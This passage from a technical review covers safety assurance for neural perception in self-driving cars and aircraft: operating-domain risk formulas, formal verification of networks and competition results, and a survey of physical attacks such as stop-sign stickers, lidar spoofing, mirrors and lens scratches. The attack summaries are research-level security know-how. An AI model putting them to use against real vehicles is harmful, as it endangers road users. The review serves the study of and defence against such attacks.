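10⁻⁷ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Half the risk now comes from conditions outside the domain, so an applicant who proved only the first term would underestimate the total risk by a factor of two.

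The formula also shows why narrowing a domain can increase the total. Suppose the manufacturer excludes rain, which halves r to 5 × 10⁻⁸ but makes exits ten times as frequent. The second term rises to 10⁻⁶, and the total becomes about five times as large. To bring it back to 2 × 10⁻⁷, the fraction of unnoticed exits would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.15 percent. The network's task is easier, but safety now depends more on whatever monitor detects the exits. ISO's standard on writing ODDs sets no requirements for this monitoring.

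How much this matters depends on whether the vehicle can detect when it has left the described operating environment. Durand and colleagues suggested using their runway detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, a limit that satellite navigation can check without the camera. Fog and glare are harder to check, because the obvious instrument for detecting them is often the camera they degrade.

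In this simple form, the formula leaves out harm from noticed exits, although a car that notices roadworks and brakes sharply may be hit from behind. If one noticed exit in 10,000 ended in harm, this would add roughly another 10⁻⁷ per hour in the first example. The value of h must also refer only to unnoticed exits, because these may be more dangerous than the average exit. For example, the low sun that hides a pedestrian from the detector may also blind the monitor. Measuring u is difficult because an unnoticed exit leaves no warning in the vehicle's log. Engineers have to find such exits through other records, such as data from a nearby weather station, or stage exits deliberately.

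### A list of runways, a fenced depot and a city street

A manufacturer that restricts its aircraft to a list of runways can survey each one, and airport staff keep most people and vehicles away. The aircraft can still leave its operating domain when the weather changes or a vehicle strays onto the runway, but it can usually go around if the crew or another system notices in time.

In a fenced depot where driverless lorries move containers, the operator can change the site to fit the operating domain. It can light the yard, paint the lanes, set a low speed limit and require everyone to wear reflective vests. Conditions might still leave the domain, for example after someone leaves a gate open, but this does little harm if it is noticed, because a slow lorry can usually stop where it is. The guarantee depends on the operator keeping the gate shut and the lights working, so the safety case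 has to cover the management of the site as well as the network.

A car maker has no such control over a city street. If the car's domain excludes roadworks, heavy rain and emergency vehicles, the car might leave it once an hour. With λ = 1 and h = 10⁻², the system can miss no more than one exit in 100,000 if the second term is to stay at 10⁻⁷. The car maker can reduce the number of exits by including roadworks in the domain, but the network must then handle roadworks and the evidence for r must cover them. Stopping is also a worse response on a street than in the depot, because the car may block a junction or a fire engine.

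### What a written domain leaves out

The five image sources in *LARD 2.0* are a good test of whether a written domain includes everything that affects a network. They share the same airports, ranges of poses and good weather, so every image satisfies the same description. When Bougacha and colleagues trained a network only on images from one flight simulator, X-Plane, it did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. The sources differed in textures, lighting and how each program draws a runway, none of which the domain mentions. Training on all five sources gave the best average result, but nobody knows whether five are enough to prepare a network for a sixth source or a real camera.

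EASA calls data a *novelty* if they satisfy every parameter in the ODD but engineers would have placed them outside it had they included some missing parameter. A monitor that checks only the listed parameters can't detect a novelty, however accurately it measures them. With such a monitor, every novelty counts in the formula as an unnoticed exit.

Even a complete list of attributes would leave too many combinations to test. Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A data set the size of *LARD 2.0* would cover about 1 percent of them, even if every image showed a different combination. Some combinations are impossible, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, but five values are very few for an attribute like the angle of the sun.

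Engineers can settle for covering every pair of values instead. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. One test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Covering every group of three values means covering 15,000 combinations. Such coverage helps engineers find gaps in a data set, but it proves little about combinations of more attributes than it covers. A network might detect pedestrians when any two of dark clothes, wet roads and low sun are present, and still miss them when all three coincide.

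Rare combinations matter because fleets are large. A single test car will probably never encounter a combination that occurs once in a million hours of driving, but a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 1,000 hours a year will encounter it about ten times a year.

The environment also changes after engineers have defined the operating domain. EASA warns of *model drift*, in which the environment gradually stops matching the data the network learned from. A detector trained before electric scooters became common would have had few examples of people riding them, even though the domain description "urban road, daylight, pedestrians and cyclists" still fit the street.

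Runways change too. Bougacha and colleagues started with an open database of runway corners whose positions were typically wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more after an airport had repainted the markings. Even an error of a few metres would have spoiled the labels, so they had to correct the positions separately for each image source. An airline that relies on a list of surveyed runways therefore has to keep surveying them.

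### Deriving the domain from data

If engineers can't write down how all the attributes depend on one another, they can try to work it out from recorded operations. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are the values of its attributes. They give each point i a function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, they combine the functions for all N points:

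α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

If two recorded points each contribute 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, α(x) is 0.75. A condition belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-back records so that it should exclude at most 10 percent of future conditions of the same kind.

Unlike the convex hull, this method can leave holes. The convex hull is simpler: it is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points, so it may include conditions that never occurred. Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the data for a collision-avoidance system and tested whether each method would wrongly include it. The convex hull included 55 percent of the test points from that region, compared with 4 percent for their method. Their method's figure fell to about half a percent when they also supplied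 examples from the forbidden region.

They then compared the derived domains with the known ones for two collision-avoidance networks, using 622,110 recorded conditions for one and 385,925 for the other. More than 99 percent of the test points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But it recognised only 59 percent of the points that belonged in the first domain and 46 percent in the second, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain. Half of the test points were spread evenly over slightly more than the full range of conditions, so these figures are not percentages of flying time.

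The method could still raise false alarms in up to a tenth of ordinary conditions if used as a monitor. Each false alarm might hand control to a pilot or a backup unnecessarily, and these handovers carry their own risk. Engineers could lower the threshold, but the monitor would then accept conditions further from anything in the recordings.

Someone also has to choose the attributes first. The method can detect that a certain speed never occurs at a certain altitude, but it can't detect that brightness matters if nobody recorded brightness. Christensen and colleagues add that the method identifies where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If drivers regularly speed past a school, the derived domain will include that behaviour but exclude a safe manoeuvre that nobody recorded. They therefore recommend the method as a supplement to expert judgement.

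## Proving properties of the network itself

Once engineers have even a partial specification, they can try to prove that a network meets it. The most common specification is local robustness, which requires a correctly labelled image to keep its label when every pixel value changes by up to ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move by one brightness level. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can rise, fall or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. Nobody can test them all, so a *verifier*, a program that searches for a proof, has to analyse the whole set at once.

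The proof usually concerns a margin y, the score of the correct label minus the score of some other label. If y > 0 for every image in the set and every other label, the network's answer can't change within the set.

### Bounding the output

A typical network alternates between computing weighted sums of its inputs and applying a simple function to each sum. The function is most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Weighted sums are easy to reason about, but ReLUs make the analysis difficult because each one behaves differently depending on the sign of its input.

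Consider a network with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Both are 0.5 in the original image and ε is 0.1, so each lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂,

and it reports a pedestrian when y > 0. For the original image, h₁ and h₂ are both 0 and y is 0.3.

The method that needs the least computation is to bound the range of possible values after each operation. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₁ + x₂ − 1. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2, so y is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This result is inconclusive, because the network might report no pedestrian for some image in the set, or the bound might be loose.

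The interval bound is loose because h₁ can reach 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4, and h₂ can reach 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.6, so both can't happen in the same image. Interval bounds ignore that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same pixels. In a deep network this loss of information compounds from layer to layer, and the final range is often too wide to be useful.

*Linear relaxation* keeps some of that information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. When a ReLU's input a lies between −0.2 and 0.2, its output is never above the line from (−0.2, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), so h ≤ 0.5a + 0.1. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

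h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 = x₁ − 0.3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which does not happen with intervals. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.3 and y is at least 0. This lower bound is tighter than −0.1 but narrowly fails to prove y > 0.

### Splitting into cases

To close the remaining gap, the verifier splits the problem according to whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative. That ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier does not need to approximate it.

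- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is at most 0.2, y is at least 0.1, and this case is finished.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂. The relaxation of h₂ still gives only y ≥ 0, so the verifier splits again.
  - If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = 0.3 − (x₁ − x₂), which is at least 0.1.
  - If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then y = 0.3 − (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1.3 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.1.

So y ≥ 0.1 everywhere, and the network reports a pedestrian for every image in the set. The bound is exact, because y = 0.1 when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4.

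This procedure is *branch and bound*. Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but the verifier needed only three cases because a quickly computed bound settled the first case without splitting the other ReLU. In a real network, most of the saved computation comes from settling cases early like this, and from ReLUs that never need splitting because their input has the same sign throughout the set. Verifiers also search for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradients towards a lower y, since one image that violates the property is enough to disprove it.

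If the quickly computed bounds rarely succeed, the number of cases can double with every split, so thirty undecided ReLUs can produce more than a billion cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network violates such a property is NP-complete. Every known exact method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the annual competition for verifiers whose designer turned logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks. Each network violates its property exactly when some choice of values makes its formula true, so a verifier that was always fast would also quickly solve a notoriously hard problem in logic. Four tools nonetheless solved all 100 instances. Worst-case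 hardness doesn't make every instance hard, but it means nobody can promise an applicant that a proof attempt will finish.

### Five inputs instead of thousands

Verifiers have had their clearest success with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose networks do not take images as input. An early version used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

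Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

These proofs are strong because the inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "between these distances and at these angles" as five ranges, and the proof then covers every encounter in that part of the operating domain. For a camera, the same encounter would be a set of images that nobody knows how to write down. (The proofs still concern single pieces of advice. Whether the two aircraft then miss each other is a question about the whole control loop.)

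ACAS Xu also has a complete specification, because its designers had already computed the right advice and stored it in a table. They wanted networks only because the table was too big for the computers on board. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use the table to avoid proving anything about the network's internal workings. They train a network to imitate the table, compare the two at every grid point, and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks these stored answers first and consults the network only if it finds none.

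They tried this on simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. Their best networks matched at least 97 percent of the table. Together, the network and its list of exceptions were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for the horizontal system and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one, and they gave the right answer at every grid point. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a longer list of exceptions.

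The guarantee holds only at the grid points, but a real aircraft is nearly always between them. The software must round its inputs to the grid, or engineers need a separate argument about the gaps. An earlier version of the method, which Christensen and colleagues review, used verifiers to cover the gaps as well. It divided the space into 304,000 boxes and stored an exception for any box where it could not prove agreement. This analysis covered only fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

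Neither version could work for a pedestrian detector, which has no such table and far too many possible images to check one by one.

### What verifiers can prove about images

The 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had 24 benchmarks in its main track, with 3,373 properties in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Vibecheck came a close second. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third.

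α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of the properties, but this figure says little about cameras, because almost a third of the properties came from one benchmark of small text classifiers. Its results on the main image benchmarks were more mixed:

| Benchmark | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 38.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 20% |
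| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 11.5% |
| Networks trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 36.7% |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 20% |
| Simplified YOLO | 72 | 66 | 0 | 8.3% |

The undecided share combines timeouts, software errors and runs that ended without an answer. None of the percentages estimates how often a network is robust on ordinary images, because the benchmark designers selected the cases. For the transformers and residual networks, for example, they removed images that a simple method could verify.

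The transformers in this benchmark are tiny examples of the architecture behind most recent large AI models. They have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The permitted change was a single brightness level, and the time limit was 100 seconds. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result needs caution because the designers had removed images with known counterexamples, which makes the benchmark unlikely to expose a false proof, and because the organisers penalised ACT for ten wrong answers elsewhere.

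A perfect score on VGG-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters, is weaker evidence of scalability than the network's size suggests. The score covers only 18 properties, some of which let just one pixel vary. Such a small change probably leaves most ReLUs with a fixed sign, which lets a verifier handle a very large network. The number of undecided ReLUs is often a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters.

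YOLO is a widely used family of object detectors. The competition version takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller core than the original. The property to be proved is that at least one box still reports the original object with enough confidence. This addresses missed pedestrians but allows any number of false detections, so a car with this guarantee could still brake when nothing is there.

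The traffic-sign result is the most worrying. These networks are unusual in restricting most of their internal values to +1 or −1, which saves energy. Two of the three label more than 95 percent of German test signs correctly. The benchmark used nine images and let pixel values change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. No tool proved any of the 45 resulting properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. High accuracy on a test set evidently doesn't imply that a network's labels stay the same when those images change slightly.

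Engineers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for several such networks, each checked on 10,000 test images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, one network labelled 83.5 percent of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 percent were both correct and stable under changes of up to two brightness levels. For a similar network trained to withstand eight levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. A wider version of the first network labelled more images correctly, 85.4 percent, but the proofs covered only 60.3 percent, partly because 14 percent of its checks ran out of time, compared with 7 percent for the narrower network.

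### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic. A computer stores each number to a limited precision and rounds after every operation, so the program in the car computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The order of additions can also change the last digits, so the same weights can give different outputs on two processors. In the worked example, the margin of 0.1 is large enough that these differences don't matter, but if the proven margin were a billionth, rounding could reverse the answer.

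This has caused trouble in the competition. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules by no more than a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" just outside the permitted set, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie strictly inside the set. The organisers run it through one fixed version of the software, and if the output violates the property only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points but the counterexample doesn't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because their reference software also rounds.

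Some verifiers widen their bounds to allow for rounding. PyRAT does this on CPUs, but its developers don't claim that it does so on GPUs, which the fastest methods rely on. An applicant would also have to show that the allowance covers the vehicle's chip and the compiler used for its software.

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one such answer. Vibecheck received no penalties, even though AI wrote its code. One benchmark is designed to catch tools that report false properties as proved, with counterexamples hidden where the usual searches tend to miss them. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, was penalised on eight of that benchmark's properties, all of which have real counterexamples.

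A safety case that cites a proof therefore depends on the program that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the image through the network, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. At present, the only evidence for it is often that the tool finished and reported success. Researchers are working on verifiers that output proofs a smaller, simpler program can check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

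### Moving the camera

Changing each pixel independently models sensor noise reasonably well, but it models camera movement poorly. If the edge of a white road marking shifts by half a pixel, a pixel on that edge can change by half the full brightness range, or about 127 levels instead of one. A verifier could allow every pixel to change by that much, but then the set around every image would contain the same uniformly grey picture. The network can give that picture only one label, so no verifier could prove the network robust for two images with different labels.

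One competition benchmark avoids this by using very small camera movements. It shifts the camera in indoor scenes by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns it by angles such as 0.00025 degrees, and records the range of values each pixel takes. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a camera on any vehicle moves more than the benchmark allows.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, handle larger movements by keeping track of how the pixels move together. Their method applies to flat objects, such as road signs and runways. If a camera turns by a rotation R and shifts by t, each point of a flat surface moves in the image according to the matrix

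H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

where K describes the camera's focal length and image centre, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is its distance from the camera. Such a mapping between two views of a plane is a *homography*.

Applying H in reverse to a pixel in the new image gives its position in the original photograph, and blending the four pixels nearest that position gives its brightness. Because the photograph is fixed, every brightness in the new image is a function of the movement alone. If the camera only turns sideways, the new image depends on one angle, however many pixels it has.

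A pixel's brightness doesn't change in a straight line as the angle increases. It might go from black to white to grey as the edge of a sign passes over the pixel. Durand and colleagues therefore enclose the curve between an upper and a lower bound, each made of straight pieces. They first fit the bounds to sampled angles, but the curve might cross them between samples. To rule this out, they use a limit on how fast the brightness can change with the angle (a Lipschitz constant), much as Santa Cruz and colleagues did between the points of their grid. They divide the range of angles until they know the worst violation to within a small tolerance, then shift the bounds outwards by that amount. A verifier can use the shifted bounds in place of the fixed pixel ranges.

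They applied the method to a network that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. To keep the proof feasible, they reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels. The network was right on 594 of 656 test images, and they attempted proofs only for those 594. They could certify 16 percent of them for movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1 percent for rotations of up to 1 degree.

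An aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two milliseconds. The rotation is also small. If the camera had a 60-degree field of view, turning it by 1 degree would shift the centre of such a coarse image by about half a pixel. The training had included images rotated by up to 10 degrees and others with a distorted perspective, although it did not aim for provable robustness.

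But an uncertified image isn't necessarily one on which the network fails. The bounds may be too loose, or the verifier may run out of time. In the same paper's test on traffic signs, Durand and colleagues certified none of the images for rotations of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to a metre, but this doesn't show that the network fails on every sign. Their summary of results lists 178 timeouts for these signs, out of at most 600 checks, though a more detailed table lists none. The competition's counterexamples for networks of this type do suggest that many of the failures to certify reflect real errors by the network.

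The derivation assumes that nothing comes between the camera and the surface. The experiments vary only one kind of movement at a time, whereas a real camera on a bumpy road turns and shifts in several directions at once. The formula for shifting the camera applies only to flat surfaces, so it doesn't cover pedestrians, but the formula for a pure rotation holds for objects of any shape. Turning a camera also exposes, at the edge of the image, scenery that the original photograph doesn't contain. Durand and colleagues usually fill this gap with black. On CIFAR-10, filling it with a reflection of the image instead raised the certified share from 34 to 42 percent for sideways rotations of up to 2.5 degrees, so some of the apparent fragility comes from the black border.

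### Proofs about positions

Xwing's runway detector locates the four corners of the runway, and the aircraft's position is then calculated from them using geometry. Many other systems also find positions from keypoints, which are specific points on a known object. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) studies a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aeroplane in a 64-by-64-pixel image. For each keypoint, the network outputs a grid of scores and picks the square with the highest score.

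Earlier methods set a separate error limit for each keypoint, and these limits had to be strict because all 23 errors might combine in the worst possible way. Luo and Liu instead set one joint limit on all the errors, derived from the accuracy that the final position needs. A large error in one keypoint is then acceptable if the other errors compensate for it.

The method first computes a set guaranteed to contain every grid of scores the network could produce. An optimisation program then searches that set for scores whose peaks would violate the joint limit. If it finds none, the network is robust. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the set also contains scores the network can never produce.

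The images in the test had people or vehicles pasted into them at random. With one such object beside the aeroplane, the results depended heavily on the required accuracy:

| Permitted error in angle; sideways; in distance | Proved, joint limit | Proved, separate limits | No failure in 100 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4 m; 20 m | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| 5°; 2 m; 10 m | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
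| 2°; 0.8 m; 4 m | 71.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 1°; 0.4 m; 2 m | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |

The joint limit is a clear improvement, but at the strictest setting only 10 percent of images had a proof, while random sampling found no failure for 89 percent. Luo and Liu attribute this gap to their loose bounds. Some of the images without a proof may also have real failures, since 100 random samples can easily miss a rare one. Proofs were harder to obtain when the pasted objects covered part of the aeroplane. With four overlapping objects, only 52 percent of images had a proof even at the loosest setting.

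The set of images in these proofs contains every weighted average of the original photograph and the altered ones. If one image shows a mechanic on an airport apron and another shows the same apron without the mechanic, the set also includes an image with a half-transparent mechanic, which no camera would record. It generally does not include an image of the same mechanic standing a metre to the left.

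### Neighbourhoods of chosen images

Each of the image proofs above covers only variations on one chosen image. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten frames a second moves 1.4 metres between frames. Edges shift from one frame to the next, often by more than a pixel, so a proof about one frame usually doesn't cover the next. Even if engineers complete proofs for a million test images, the car may never record an image that any of those proofs covers.

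Engineers can still use the proofs as statistical evidence. If a verifier certifies 66 percent of a test set, about 66 percent of new images from the same distribution should be correctly labelled and stable. Each proof is certain, but extending the result from the test set to images on the road gives only a statistical guarantee. *Randomised smoothing*, which certifies larger networks by averaging their outputs over many noisy copies of an image, has the same limitation.

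Running the verifier in the vehicle on every new frame would remove the need for that step, but it is far too slow. In the competition, α,β-CROWN often took between 20 and 35 seconds to complete a proof for TinyImageNet on a data-centre graphics processor, and a car has a tenth of a second. Even a fast enough verifier could prove only that small changes to the frame do not change the network's answer, because a new frame, unlike a test image, has no label checked by a person. If the network misses a pedestrian in the frame and in every slightly altered version of it, the proof would succeed despite the error.

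## Deliberate attacks and certified defences

A low error rate on test images offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for a rare failure and then reproduce it. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign with a pattern that a sign detector misreads, every car with that detector may misread the sign, even if the pattern would rarely occur by chance. If 2,000 such cars pass the sign each day, one sticker could cause 2,000 errors a day.

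More formally, let A(x) be the set of images into which an attacker can turn an ordinary image x. A test estimates P(f(x) is wrong). Against an attacker, the relevant quantity is

P(f(x′) is wrong for at least one x′ in A(x)),

which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call the adversarial risk. It is still a probability, because the attacker has to start from whatever scene chance provides, but only the worst image in A(x) counts. If every x had a million variants and the network got exactly one of them wrong, its error rate on random variants would be one in a million and its adversarial risk would be 1.

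Engineers cannot use past records to estimate how often attacks will happen, as they can with snowfall, because the frequency depends on what attackers stand to gain and how much effort an attack takes. Both can change suddenly when someone publishes a new method.

### What an attacker can change

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Examples | Covered by a proof about small pixel changes? |
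|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, after the camera has recorded them | The vehicle's software or data links | Faint noise added to each frame | Yes, up to ε |
| Objects in the scene | A place where the camera will look | Stickers, posters, projected lane markings | Rarely, because the changes are large |
| The sensor or the signal it receives | A line of sight to the sensor, or a moment alone with it | Laser pulses, a scratched lens cover | Rarely, for the same reason |

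The proofs in the previous section mostly concern the first row. But rewriting camera frames requires access to the vehicle's electronics, which roadside attackers do not need. Someone with that access may find it easier to interfere with the brakes.

Some attacks work without the network making a mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an attack that projects false lane markings or obstacles into the scene, where they look real to people as well. A network that reports a projected lane marking gives the same answer as a person labelling the image would, so no proof of robustness would help.

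Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, they have the network's weights and can search directly for inputs that cause errors. Without the weights, they can design the attack on a substitute network and hope it transfers to the real one.

### Stickers on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign. Their network then misclassified it as the sign they had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving car. This became a standard example of the danger, but the researchers had built the network themselves and knew its weights. The network also only classified pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must find the sign first.

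Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks of this kind on four commercially available car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign, including the one from 2017. The cars' networks were secret, so the researchers designed the patterns using two public networks. Of the 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The average success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks.

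Wang and colleagues think one major reason is the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Suppose such a car gets five independent chances to read a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability 0.5. To hide the sign, the attack must succeed all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent.

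Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. All six attacks failed on the one car that had no memory for stop signs, and the only car on which any attack succeeded did have it. The difference between the public networks and the cars' own networks may matter more. The tests were also small, and Wang and colleagues ran them in bright sun at 5 mph. An attack that fails in all three trials could still have a true success rate as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

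Later work supports the argument that false signs are easier to achieve. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look to people like logos or graffiti. Two commercial systems mistook them for road signs in 97 percent of tests. In a separate evaluation of a whole driving system, the patterns triggered an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

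Attackers can also adapt to the rest of the vehicle. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that none of the representative earlier methods for hiding objects caused a collision or a traffic violation when tested against a complete driving system. It then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole system, which made them much more effective. A car that withstands every published attack may therefore still fail against a new one.

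### Attacks on lidar and cameras

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after t seconds, the object is ct/2 metres away, where c is the speed of light. The receiver can't easily distinguish its own echo from the light of another laser, so an attacker can add false points or mask real ones.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) that lidar spoofing works on a moving target. Their roadside equipment tracked the lidar on an approaching car from up to 110 metres away. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h, the equipment hid a pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. That is roughly the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time.

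A person was driving that car, so the test measured only perception. In a slower test, the open-source driving system Autoware controlled the vehicle. The attack hid an inflatable mock car, which the vehicle hit at no more than 5 km/h. In another run, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. The detector in these runs was a conventional program that groups nearby points, so replacing the neural network would not have removed the weakness. Sato and colleagues did not test any commercial robotaxi, and they note that operators may have their own defences.

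Some newer lidars send pulses in pairs with a random gap between them and reject echoes with the wrong gap. Manufacturers added this to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but it also hinders attackers. Sato and colleagues developed an attack that gets past it. The attack hid the pedestrian every time at 60 km/h and distances beyond 40 metres. Its success rate was 50 percent between 20 and 30 metres, but the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without an attack, so that result doesn't show that the attack had an effect.

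In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) propose also varying the relative strength of the two pulses. Both pulses travel to the same object and back, so they weaken by the same factor and the ratio of their strengths doesn't change. An attacker must therefore match two random numbers instead of one. With a pedestrian 40 metres away, the check raised the share of measurements that succeeded under attack from zero to 73 percent. But the tests were indoors and covered only one kind of attack, and the check was applied afterwards to recorded data. Nonaka and colleagues have yet to show it working on the chip in real time.

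Lasers are not the only way to mislead a vehicle's sensors:

- *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors to redirect a lidar's own beams, which added objects to the scene or removed them.
- *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) engraved scratches on a camera's cover and found that, in conditions that favoured the attack, they shifted estimates of a vehicle's distance by much more than the usual error.
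- *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a pattern on another vehicle that makes it seem to cut in, so that the car behind brakes.
- Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, used false lidar points to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. They could detect the attack by comparing that estimate with motion sensors.

A successful attack on one sensor does not always cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such attacks, traces the steps from each attack to its consequences. For an attack that hides an object to cause a collision, it generally has to continue without much interruption, the object has to be close, and the software that combines the sensor data has to prioritise the lidar over the other sensors.

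### Randomised smoothing

Unlike these defences, randomised smoothing comes with a proof, and it works with a network of any size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image x, they add noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The label g(x) is the one that f returns most often over all such noisy copies.

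Suppose that f returns label A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B when given noisy copies of the image x. An attacker adds a change δ to x. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The noisy copies are then centred on x + δ instead of x, but if ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the probabilities can't change much.

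To find out how much they can change, Cohen and colleagues work out which f would be best for the attacker. It turns out to be one with flat boundaries at right angles to δ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Even for this f,

- the probability of A is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and
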